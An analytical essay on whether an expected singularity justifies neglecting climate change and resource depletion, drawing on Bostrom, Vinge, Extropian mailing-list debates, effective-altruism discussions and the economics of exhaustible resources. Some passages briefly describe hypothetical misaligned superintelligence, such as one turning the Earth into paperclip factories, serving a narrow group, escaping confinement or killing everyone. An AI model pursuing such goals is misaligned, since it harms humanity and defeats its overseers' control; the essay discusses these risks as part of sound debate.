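# Would the Singularity Make Climate Change and Resource Depletion Moot?

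## The singularity, and the claim that it would make other problems moot

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that human affairs no longer follow their familiar course. Some people who expect it within decades conclude that climate change, resource depletion and other slow problems don't need much attention now. They argue that machines far cleverer than any human will solve these problems, destroy us first, or change the world so much that today's plans will be worthless.

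People can respond to climate change by cutting the emissions that cause warming (mitigation) and by reducing the harm that warming does, for instance by building sea walls or breeding crops for hotter summers (adaptation). Resource depletion means using up a stock, such as oil, copper ore or groundwater, faster than nature or exploration replaces it. Work on these problems costs money now, but most of its benefits come over decades, so a prediction that everything will be different by then would directly weaken the case for doing it.

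### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

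In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's passage. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" scenarios in their heads. Minds that ran those simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals, and would invent even greater minds on an even shorter timescale. Vinge thought this could happen through computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology, as well as AI, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He took the word from John von Neumann, as recalled by Stanislaw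 Ulam, though he thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it we would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

That remark points to a weaker idea, now called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The singularity is the stronger claim that planning itself would no longer work. During the industrial revolution, steam and factories changed how nearly everyone lived, but people kept forecasting, budgeting and building for their grandchildren. AI could transform the economy on that scale and leave a sea wall just as useful as before.

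Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the term, reached it by a different argument. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, summarises Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as predicting that by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields will let people transcend biology and upload their brains to computers. Kurzweil's evidence is a large collection of exponential curves, such as transistor density, the cost of DNA sequencing and economic output, which he expects to continue more or less unabated until they hit physical limits. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time, so it yields no singularity. Aaronson answered that the idea also requires the timescale of each burst of growth to shrink. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one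 before, the doublings take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … years, so infinitely many would fit into twenty years, although physical limits would stop the growth well before then.

Writers use "singularity" in different ways. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion. But Yudkowsky complained in a comment on Aaronson's post that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to keep progress on his predicted curve. It is clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for the process of machines designing better machines, and "singularity" for the upheaval that might follow.

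### The claim in its proponents' words

The Extropians, a libertarian movement of technological optimists around Max More, argued about these questions in the 1990s. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) introduced their outlook with the words "Forget eco-panic, limits to growth, even death". This is a secondhand summary from a newspaper that also called them a cult, so it is weak evidence of what they believed, and their own mailing list is a better source.

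In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list in December 1996 that there was no use discussing anything that takes place in a world with transhumans, meaning minds beyond the human level. He wrote, "They'll solve it in seconds." As evidence, he said that a program that had taken him days to write while he was on Prozac took him about fifteen minutes to repair and improve once he was off it, and he asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. He sorted problems into "pre-Singularity" ones, such as nanotechnology and AI, which people must work on now, and "post-Singularity" ones, such as reviving frozen bodies, which they can leave alone because all costs by then will be "effectively zero". He put climate and resources in neither group, but his general rule was that "we should make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else".

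Vinge, who made the idea of the singularity famous, also described darker versions of it. His 1993 essay lists the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes and dismisses the hope of keeping a superhuman mind safely confined. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for a seminar series on long-term thinking, he added that the singularity, almost by definition, makes long-term thinking "an impractical thing". But he spent the talk on futures without a singularity, in which planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal, environmental and resource threats would still exist, and environmental stress could feed a nuclear confrontation capable of ending civilisation. He still considered the singularity the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe, but he did not conclude that people could stop planning.

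### Bostrom's list and its condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful statement in the early 2000s. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as a mind far better than the cleverest people at nearly everything, including wisdom, social skill and scientific creativity. The definition excludes chess computers, corporations and the scientific community. He expects such a mind to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. His examples are very powerful computers, weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, self-reproducing interstellar probes, an end to ageing and disease, fine control of mood and motivation, mind uploading, revival of cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later treatment) and fully realistic virtual reality. Most of these depend on mature molecular manufacturing, the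 ability to build things with atomic precision.

No energy or climate technology appears on the list. A few pages later, Bostrom names the problems that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology would be capable of eliminating": disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. He doesn't explain how it would eliminate environmental destruction, and he claims only that it could. Whether it would depends, in his account, on its having a friendly top goal, one that covers at least all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. (Later writers call AI that reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend "aligned".) He describes several ways this could fail. The builders might have it serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might specify the goal badly and get a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Or it might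 deliver a false utopia, which seems desirable in advance but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

In one passage, Bostrom came close to claiming that superintelligence would make other problems moot. He wrote that people would not need to answer many questions themselves, including questions of policy and long-term planning, if they had superintelligence "or were about to get" it. His warning against complacency concerns how people build the machine. He never advised anyone to drop environmental work.

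He does argue that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he thinks it is safer for it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, people face the risks of AI, and a friendly AI then protects them from the other dangers. If nanotechnology comes first, they face its dangers without that help and must still face the risks of AI afterwards. This argument works for hazards that haven't arrived yet, so it applies poorly to climate change, which is already under way and does damage every year until superintelligence is built.

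### Complacency on the Extropians list

Yudkowsky's 1996 post was a reply to people who thought the idea was making the list's members lazy. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member, had protested that many extropians saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", with no better support than Marxists had for the dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996) quoted the protest and agreed with it in *Singularity-worship*. Rogers (1996) replied to Forste, calling the singularity "an excuse not to do anything" and recommending that people act as though it will never happen, if only to get things done. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that he was telling people to go and build something, and asked how anyone got from that to inactivity.

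Three days later Peter McCluskey told the list that he found the idea one of the most powerful motivators possible, because a sudden transition makes it easy to imagine one person tipping the balance between friendly machines and hostile ones. Sandberg (1996) replied with a guess, not based on data, that 95% of people would instead become passive because they feared the responsibility. McCluskey's own admission that the singularity had made him "more complacent" in a few areas, such as cryonics research, is more telling. Leitl (1996) answered, "The harm's done, already," and pointed out that nobody could be certain the singularity would come and that one more competent researcher would make a large difference in so small a field. Although the idea motivated McCluskey in general, he had put less effort into the problems he expected the machines to handle, and that is the effect to look for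 with climate change.

An episode in the summer of 1997 settled the matter for Yudkowsky. That August he posted a message, *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), which began by recalling the old quarrel and the charge that the singularity concept could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". He attributed that line to Sandberg with an "I believe"; he had quoted it the previous December without naming an author. He had answered then that the singularity frees people from worrying about the far future and lets them concentrate on the near term. It "validated, not invalidated, our current efforts", and he found it unbelievable that someone could read about it and then sit back and wait.

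Then a professor Yudkowsky knew read his essay on the singularity, liked it, and said, "Perhaps I'll retire, since everything I do is going to be obsoleted anyway." The professor was working on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky asked him whether that work wasn't useful now, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring the singularity about. The professor agreed and said he guessed he wouldn't retire then. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't claim to understand what had happened or how to prevent it, but that Sandberg had been right. He asked the list how to present the idea so that others wouldn't react the same way.

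The evidence here is one man's account of one conversation with a professor who may have been half joking and who changed his mind within a minute. The reasoning that changed his mind deserves more attention than the anecdote. Better chickens feed people this year, so they are valuable however soon the machines arrive. But much of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later, in the period that Yudkowsky said nobody needs to worry about, so his defence of present work applies to chicken breeding but not to climate engineering.

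The replies had the same gap. Russell (1997) told Yudkowsky that if everyone sat back to worship the singularity, it would never happen, because technical people have to build it. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, distinguished passive optimism ("Things will get better, so I can as well relax") from dynamic optimism ("We can make things better"). He suggested telling people that their choices decide which singularity they get, such as one in which a small elite transcends and leaves everyone else behind, or one that nobody tries to steer. Another member, Rick Knight, had felt "a well of apathy" on reading Yudkowsky because he felt forbidden to imagine what would come after the singularity. Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: Singularity Passivity*, answered that speculation about a mind bounded only by the laws of physics was closer to theology than to science, and proposed discussing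 the years before the singularity instead, particularly how to limit social upheaval while speeding up technology.

Yudkowsky later made working toward the singularity part of the definition of a Singularitarian. *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and "who works to that end", whereas an earlier definition required only advocacy of the idea. Yudkowsky (2002) criticized Kurzweil on the same ground in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, writing that Kurzweil's entire being was directed toward predicting the singularity and not toward nudging it in any direction. All of this is advice against idleness about AI, and hardly any of it gives a person a reason to keep working on something else.

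### Cascio and Aaronson

The futurist Jamais Cascio stated the environmental objection in the title of a 2007 piece, "The Singularity is not a sustainability strategy". A year later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued it at length. He claimed that superintelligent AI and the rest of Kurzweil's programme are less likely within a century than enthusiasts suppose, and that they do not "obviate the need to address mundane matters such as war, poverty, disease, climate change".

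Most of the post supports the first half. Aaronson gives five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. Easier prerequisite questions remain unanswered. A goal so distant may turn out to be wrong for reasons nobody can yet see. Some clever people already work on it, so others have less need to. The Doomsday Argument, a probabilistic argument about when in human history a typical person should expect to live, ought to temper hopes of billions of glorious years ahead. And his own brief experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

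That last guess now looks wrong. In a later post, *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson put the chance that superintelligent AI destroys all humans at 2%, jokingly taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might. Yudkowsky had attacked the original guess in the comments at the time. He wrote that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away, and that powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. Yudkowsky was right about that. But if the timing is that hard to predict, nobody can count on AI arriving early either, and neglecting a slow problem because AI is coming means counting on that.

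The second half of the thesis doesn't depend on the guess. Aaronson describes a world exhausting its natural resources, ruining its oceans and "supercharging its climate", where technology is often powerless against basic problems and millions die for trivial reasons. Humanity has to get through that world to reach any singularity. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that people can't wait until they have secured universal well-being to turn to advanced technology, so they should divide the labour. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the problems taken strictly in order, and dividing the labour would still leave plenty of people working on the climate.

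### What the claim has to assume

The fatalistic versions of the claim require only a machine powerful enough to end human affairs or change them beyond recognition. The hopeful version, in which AI solves warming and scarcity, depends on a chain of five premises.

1. **AI of the required power arrives.** Leitl's reminder from 1996 still applies: growth curves can flatten and delay it indefinitely.
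2. **It arrives in time.** Schroeder, in *No time for the singularity*, argues that climate change sets "a hard deadline on global transformation", whether or not anyone is ready.
3. **It is able to solve the problem.** Clemmensen assumed that a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics permit. Those laws still set a price, such as the minimum energy it takes to pull carbon dioxide back out of the air.
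4. **Someone uses it to solve the problem.** This is Bostrom's condition about goals, and it fails if the machine serves a small group with other priorities as surely as it fails if the machine wants paperclips.
5. **It can undo the harm done meanwhile.** The early writers barely touched this one. A machine that halts warming in 2060 does nothing for a person who drowned in a flood in 2045.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The last three can also be partly true, since an AI might solve half of a problem, for some countries, after some of the damage has become permanent.

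## Three forms of the argument and whether they justify doing less

The mailing-list dispute of the 1990s returned in the 2020s among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They sort problems into "cause areas" such as global health, farm animals and nuclear war. As more of them came to expect powerful AI within years, some began to say that this settled which area should take priority. In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research group Rethink Priorities published an essay on whether that follows. They had often heard the claim from potential funders and from people who doubted the point of their own non-AI projects.

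AI undercuts a project when it removes the value the project would have had, as a cheap vaccine would undercut a new hospital ward for the same disease. AI only outweighs a project when the project keeps its value but work on AI is worth more. Anyone who says the singularity makes climate change moot is claiming that it undercuts climate work. The essay separates three arguments for this claim, and they fail in different places.

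### AI will solve it

The five premises behind the hopeful form come down to three:

1. Aligned superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. It will solve the problem better and more cheaply than people can.
3. Leaving the problem alone until then costs little.

So work on the problem now is worth almost nothing.

Clatterbuck and her co-author mostly grant that AI is coming and will matter enormously. They object that people who say AI will solve a problem appeal to superhuman ability instead of explaining how AI would solve it. Someone has to invent a solution, make it practical and reliable, and then deploy it. Intelligence helps most with the inventing, while the later steps also depend on hardware, energy supply and fitting new systems to old ones.

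The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives examples of these delays in slides for a World Bank conference. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because they had to learn from use on real roads, which people allow only gradually. Factories had to reorganise and change their business models to make use of electricity. A related essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues more generally that the benefits of AI arrive when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself.

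That last claim goes further than the examples can support. Human managers ran the electrified factories, and a superintelligence with robots might build things far faster than they did. The bottlenecks are better evidence for a late solution than for no solution. But delay alone weakens the hopeful argument when a problem does harm every year.

Laws, customs and opposed interests may be harder to overcome than engineering problems. Effective HIV drugs exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. The Rethink Priorities essay cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. If an aligned AI obeys human law, and the law forbids an efficient solution, somebody still has to campaign to change it. The people who benefit from a problem will also have AI. Oil companies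 have a commercial interest in selling oil, whereas nobody has one in making malaria more drug-resistant. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve flawed institutions and leave only progress.

Leaving work to future AI sometimes makes sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, a search that starts today makes a difference only until then. The paper advises against waiting when a challenge arrives before superintelligence can help with it, when the chance to deal with it closes early, or when the response takes years to set up, as new treaties and institutions do. It applies these tests mainly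 to issues such as seizures of power and the law of outer space, but climate change meets all of them fairly plainly. It is already doing harm, every year of emissions adds to the carbon dioxide in the air, and power grids and treaties are slow to build.

Clatterbuck and her co-author also raise a parity objection. If a superintelligence will solve our problems, it will solve AI safety too, so people could also neglect that. Anyone who uses the slogan to justify neglecting malaria but not AI safety would have to explain why the two differ.

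People can't leave one part of AI safety, aligning the first superintelligence, to an aligned superintelligence, because they won't have one yet. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that people shouldn't wait to worry about alignment until they know how to build intelligent machines, because they must solve it before they train a transformative system. The research may take many years, with each step depending on the one before.

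Alignment earns this exemption because it has to be solved before AGI arrives, but other problems have deadlines before then too. A child who would catch malaria next year needs a bed net this year. Anyone who defends AI safety work this way accepts that timing decides which problems can wait, and so has to look at the timing of each one. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes a claim of this kind about climate change, that AGI will probably arrive before the projected severe effects. Even if that is true, climate change could still do a lot of ordinary damage before AGI arrives. The claim also concerns when the harm occurs, while the opportunity to prevent a tonne of emissions comes decades before the harm it would cause.

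### AI will kill us

The fatalistic form needs no help from the machines:

1. Misaligned superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon.
2. If it does, nothing people did about other problems will matter.

So the only work worth doing is work that makes this less likely.

Even if extinction is likely, it doesn't follow that only one problem is worth working on. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, the figure the philosopher Toby Ord has given for AI over a century. Then other work keeps 90% of its later value in expectation. At 50%, it keeps half. The later value falls close to zero only if extinction is almost certain, and even then any good the work does beforehand still counts.

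Clatterbuck and her co-author compare this with nuclear war, which would also make most present efforts pointless, yet hardly anyone concludes that people should work only on preventing it. Someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons may call the comparison unfair, and the authors agree that the risks differ in degree. But a difference in degree is a reason to spend more on AI, not a reason to think other spending is useless. They add that some AI disasters would leave people or animals alive in terrible conditions, such as a permanent tyranny or vastly more factory farms. Earlier work on other causes might matter more than ever in those futures.

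Some people combine the hopeful and fatalistic forms into a dilemma, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents as a sceptic's argument. They argue that a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve them, so nobody needs to prepare for anything except alignment.

The dilemma works only if those are the only two outcomes and little happens before them. In 1951 Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction about nuclear weapons. Unless something quite unforeseeable happened, he wrote, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. None of these came about, and conventional arms, diplomacy and treaties remained important. One failed forecast proves little about AI, but nuclear weapons show that a technology can be enormously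 important and still leave most of the world's problems in place, partly changed.

### AI will upset every plan

The remaining form makes no prediction about whether AI will be good or bad:

1. AI will change technology, law and the economy so much that nobody can foresee how today's projects will turn out.
2. People will understand their options far better afterwards.
3. They can save their resources and act then.

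So they should wait.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that waiting does little harm. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that more knowledge is always on its way, so the same reasoning could postpone nearly anything. Fields that stop work lose experts and funding, and may have nobody left to act once the future is clearer. Some knowledge will also stay valid. Facts about what makes chickens suffer, for example, probably won't change much, whatever happens to the poultry industry. The reasoning also counts against AI projects, since the AI systems and laws of 2035 may differ greatly from those that safety researchers study now.

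They also suggest, less convincingly, that if nobody has any idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities cancel out and the present estimate stands. That holds only if the possible gains are large and likely enough to offset the possible losses. If there is an 80% chance that AI makes a project irrelevant, the project would have to become five times as valuable in the other 20% of cases to break even. Some projects might, but most probably won't, because there are many ways for a plan to become obsolete and only a few for it to become five times as useful.

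Lizka and Ben_West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, take the upheaval much more seriously. They wrote the review in two or three days at the request of an animal charity, Anima International, and call it rough. They expect that by about 2035 little about the world will be as it is today. Unless there is a specific reason to think a project's effects would survive such a change, they would value any effects after it at roughly zero. This removes the later effects from the estimate of a project's value, which Clatterbuck's cancellation leaves unchanged.

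A commenter objected by describing six possible futures for 2050 and asking whether McDonald's would still be keeping its promise to buy only cage-free eggs in each. In three of them the promise no longer matters, for instance because no physical humans are left or everyone eats cultivated meat. In the other three it still stands, because McDonald's survives a radical change, AGI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. The commenter saw no reason to treat the last three as too improbable to matter. One author replied that even the normal-looking futures will probably be stranger than people imagine, but weakened the claim to say only that nobody should assume the promise keeps a constant value.

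Even on their harsher view, waiting is the wrong response. They recommend heavily discounting any ordinary project that takes ten years or more to help animals, and favouring work that produces results quickly. So even a person who fully accepts that AI will upset every long plan has a reason to choose shorter plans but not to stop.

### Chickens, bed nets, emissions and ores

The strength of all three forms depends on similar facts about a problem: when the benefits of present work arrive, what stands in the way of a solution, and what harm a late solution could not undo. All three are therefore much stronger for some problems than for others.

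The Rethink Priorities essay uses factory farming as its example. AI might invent a way to grow meat in vats for a fraction of the price of conventional meat. Clatterbuck and her co-author thought that building the plants would take years, during which better conditions on farms would still help a great many animals. A commenter replied that it might take only a couple of years, because AI could skip years of trial and error and design faster construction methods, and newly rich investors could pay for many plants at once. One of the two writers conceded that capacity was not a significant bottleneck.

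The author stood by the argument about social and legal barriers. Shoppers have been slow to take up meat substitutes, and meat companies will use AI to defend their business. An aligned AI might not object to factory farming. If "aligned" means following the preferences most people show in their behaviour, such an AI could make the farms more efficient and much larger. In that case, the arrival of AI would make campaigns to change people's attitudes more valuable. As the author admitted, nobody knows how quickly tastes would shift if cultured meat became far cheaper than chicken.

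For the campaigns that charities run now, Lizka and Ben_West start from an existing cost-effectiveness estimate of Anima International's work in Poland, which assumed that companies' welfare promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. With a rough allowance for AI, the median fell to nine. They don't strongly endorse that figure, but it gives a sense of scale. If each year of a promise helps about the same number of hens, the campaign loses about three-quarters of its value.

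The conclusion is quite different for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping families from malaria-carrying mosquitoes. A commenter noticed that the essay never discussed them, although they have probably received more money from effective altruists than any other programme. The nets last about three years, so the prospect of AI should change a donor's mind only if the donor thinks AI will end malaria or humanity within about four years.

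Malaria is also one of the problems that AI seems most likely to help solve, since better drugs and vaccines would help a lot and no industry has an interest in keeping the disease around. The case for bed nets is still just as strong, because a net bought this year does nearly all its good before any plausible cure could reach the village. A cure in 2035 would come too late for a child who died in 2027. How easily AI could solve a problem is therefore a separate question from how much it weakens the case for working on that problem now.

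Cutting emissions is more like the chickens than the nets. Closing a coal plant cleans the local air straight away, but most of the climate benefit accumulates over decades because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. People already know how to make electricity without burning coal. The main obstacles are construction, money, law and resistance from fossil fuel sellers, who can use AI for lobbying as easily as anyone else.

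Even if the hopeful story comes true, avoiding a tonne of emissions today still has some value. It prevents the warming that tonne would have caused before machines removed it, and it saves the cost of removal. Cuts made today would be worthless only if AI made removal nearly free and removed the carbon before the extra warming harmed anyone. If the fatalistic story comes true, the only benefits of cutting emissions are those that arrive before the end.

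Timing affects which climate work looks best. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post of January 2025, asked people in every field to plan as though transformative AI were likely. A commenter applied this to climate change and concluded that people should concentrate on disasters that could strike within a couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of a North Atlantic current system. Adaptation would then become a higher priority relative to cutting emissions. That seems right, but the commenter gives no reason to think that emission cuts have lost all their value.

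The hopeful argument works best for mineral scarcity. Using copper doesn't destroy it. The metal stays in pipes, cables and scrapyards, so a later civilisation with cheap energy and capable robots could recover most of it, or find another material that conducts electricity. Much of the difficulty is technical or economic, which is where AI should help most. Political obstacles would remain, because owners of existing mines like high prices and people living near new mines object to them. But a late solution would restore nearly everything except the wealth that people went without in the meantime. The argument therefore weakens the case for conserving copper for people in 2080 much more than the case for cutting emissions for them. It applies less well to oil and some aquifers, which are harder to restore once burnt or drained.

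| Present work | When most of the benefit falls | What blocks a solution | What a late solution cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Within about three years | Money and delivery | The lives of people who died of malaria |
| Cage-free campaigns | Over years or decades, while companies keep their promises | Tastes, law and the meat industry | The suffering of animals already killed |
| Emission cuts | Mostly over decades, with cleaner air at once | Construction, cost, law and fossil-fuel interests | Lives, homes and species lost to warming |
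| Conserving minerals | Often decades away | Energy, cost and permission to mine | Mainly the wealth people went without |

### When AI takes only part of the value

One formula covers these cases. Suppose, unrealistically, that everyone knows AI will arrive in exactly ten years. Let *b* be the share of a project's benefit that comes before then, and let *k* be the fraction of the later benefit that remains after AI arrives. The project keeps *b* + (1 − *b*)*k* of its original value. A bed net delivers all its benefit within the ten years, so *b* = 1 and it keeps its full value. A project that would have delivered its benefit evenly over forty years has *b* = 0.25, and if *k* = 0.3, it keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 48%. Where AI makes a problem worse or raises the stakes, *k* can be greater than 1.

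A loss of half or more is therefore quite plausible for slow projects. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay objected that it had refuted only the extreme claim that other work becomes useless. If AI takes away 50 to 90% of a project's expected value, the commenter argued, that would still have "profound implications" for where money should go. The essay's authors accepted that the prospect of an AI solution could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but they refused to apply a standard discount to all of them because AI could also increase the value of some. They are right to refuse, as the four cases above show. But each slow project still needs its own estimate, and many will turn out to be worth much less than they seemed before accounting for AI.

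Whether a project that has lost 70% of its value should keep its funding depends on how much good the money would do elsewhere. If the project once did ten times as much good per dollar as the best alternative, it still does three times as much, but if the two were once equal, the alternative now does more than three times as much good as the project. Another commenter on the essay proposed a budget along these lines, with less money for climate, poverty and animal projects whose benefits come slowly, more for AI, and no cut to work on nuclear and pandemic risks, which AI may increase.

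The most serious objection in the comments was about outweighing. One reader wrote that people favour work on AI mainly because AI is a very big deal. They could agree that most other work is as valuable as it ever was and still want to move the money to AI. Clatterbuck replied that the essay's question would be unimportant if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but she doubted that this was generally true. She added that the right choice depends on how others are spending their money and on what each person is good at. The reader answered that AI plainly undercuts some projects but might still outweigh nearly all of them, and that the essay hadn't shown otherwise.

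The authors then suggested, as examples, that there might be large projects on climate change or factory farming that would do a great deal of good and that AI would not do particularly well, and that restrictions on the ingredients of biological weapons would become more valuable if AI gave everyone the knowledge to use them. These suggestions are reasonable, but the reader's argument is stronger. Settling the matter would require comparing how much good AI work and other work do, and the essay deliberately left that comparison out.

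However, outweighing only supports moving the next dollar or researcher to AI, which is a much narrower conclusion than that climate change is moot. Even that case weakens as more people move and the best opportunities fill up. Outweighing gives little reason to drop a carbon tax or a ban on new coal plants, since dropping either would free hardly any money or talent for AI safety. It also can't justify doing less overall. The professor who thought of retiring from chicken breeding couldn't have appealed to outweighing, because he didn't plan to take up AI safety instead.

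## Economic theory and resource depletion: waiting for a substitute

The formula for projects that lose part of their value assumed that everyone knows AI will arrive in exactly ten years. Economists have worked for almost a century on a more realistic version of the problem, usually with oil as the example. They ask how fast people should use up a resource if something may one day replace it. Their models show when the possibility of a substitute should change what people do now, and by how much.

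### Hotelling's rule and the backstop

The American economist Harold Hotelling gave the basic answer in 1931. The owner of a barrel of oil can sell it today and put the money in the bank, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the oil gains value more slowly than money in the bank, every owner will want to sell now. If it gains value faster, nobody will. Some owners sell while others hold only when the two rates are equal, so

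*y*(*t*) = *y*(0)e^(*rt*)

where *r* is the interest rate and *y* is the royalty, the part of the price left after paying to extract the oil. At 5% interest, a royalty of $20 doubles in about 14 years. The rising price makes buyers save oil for the uses they value most.

Hotelling's rule gives the growth of the royalty but not its starting level, which depends on what happens when the oil runs out. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, supplied that end point with the idea of a "backstop technology", a substitute available in practically unlimited supply at a fixed cost. Buyers switch when oil becomes as expensive as the backstop. If oil costs nothing to extract, its royalty at the switch date *T* equals the backstop's cost *P*, and today's royalty is that amount discounted back to the present:

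*y*(0) = *P*e^(−*rT*)

Suppose the backstop costs $100 per barrel's worth of energy, the switch is 40 years away and the interest rate is 5%. Today's royalty is about $13.50. If engineers find a way to cut the backstop's cost to $60, today's royalty falls to about $8.10, even though nobody will use the backstop for another 40 years. The date of the switch affects today's royalty even more. In Nordhaus's illustration, a royalty of one-tenth of the backstop's cost falls to one-hundredth if the time to the switch doubles.

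In this model, the efficient plan uses up the oil just as the substitute takes over, because any oil left after that would be wasted. This is the respectable version of the claim that people needn't save resources for a future in which no one will need them.

But Nordhaus attached conditions that the slogan omits. He applied the argument only to "appropriable" resources, whose owners receive all the rewards and bear all the penalties of using them. The argument also requires markets where people can buy oil for delivery decades ahead and insure against events such as the failure of a promised new reactor. He knew of no market that sold such insurance. Without these markets, owners face risks that society could spread widely, so they demand a higher return and sell too fast. Few look several decades ahead to check whether everyone's planned sales add up to the amount in the ground. He concluded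 that existing markets might be an unreliable way to allocate exhaustible resources.

Nordhaus expected the backstop to be nuclear power, either from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, or from fusion. He thought resource scarcity would lose its economic importance once the economy had completed the switch. More than fifty years later, breeders supply very little of the world's electricity and fusion supplies none. Looking back on the paper, Verbruggen admired the concept of a backstop but called the choice of nuclear power unfounded. Galiana pointed out that Nordhaus considered environmental limits but couldn't foresee how much carbon would come to constrain energy use. Emissions from burning fossil fuels have turned out to be a more pressing problem than running out of them.

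### When nobody knows the date

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal made the substitute's date uncertain in a 1974 paper on the optimal depletion of exhaustible resources. The heart of the problem fits into one expression. Let δ be the rate at which people discount future welfare, and let λ be the substitute's arrival rate, the yearly chance that it arrives given that it hasn't arrived yet. Write *u*(*c*) for the welfare people get from using an amount *c* of the resource, and *W*(*S*) for the value of everything after the arrival if a stock *S* is left at that point. Expected welfare is then

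∫ e^(−(δ+λ)*t*) [*u*(*c*) + λ*W*(*S*)] d*t*

The factor e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the substitute hasn't arrived by year *t*. If *W* doesn't depend on *S*, nothing people do beforehand can change the second term. They should then plan as if no substitute were coming, but discount the future at δ + λ instead of δ. So the uncertainty acts like a higher discount rate only when the substitute's arrival makes the leftover stock irrelevant.

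Oil meets the condition if the substitute is so cheap that nobody wants oil afterwards. Extinction also meets it, because nobody would be left to use anything, so the shortcut of adding AI's arrival rate to the discount rate suits the fatalistic form of the argument quite well. Climate change doesn't meet it, because the carbon dioxide would still be in the air when an aligned AI arrived. Using the shortcut in a climate calculation therefore assumes that the clean-up is free and instant.

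Suppose, generously, that AI has a 10% yearly arrival rate and completely solves a problem the moment it arrives, so that earlier work on the problem brings no further benefit. The chance that the problem still stands after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*). A benefit due in 3 years then keeps 74% of its value, while one due in 40 years keeps only 2%, so a slow project is nearly worthless under these assumptions.

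If there is also a 30% chance that AI never solves the problem, because it never becomes capable enough, its owners want something else, or the obstacle was never technical, the share of a benefit that survives becomes 0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.1*t*). That share is 82% for the benefit due in 3 years and 31% for the one due in 40 years, which was about 2% before.

| Chance that AI never solves the problem | Due in 3 years | Due in 10 years | Due in 20 years | Due in 40 years |
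|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 77% | 43% | 22% | 12% |
| 30% | 82% | 56% | 39% | 31% |
| 50% | 87% | 68% | 57% | 51% |

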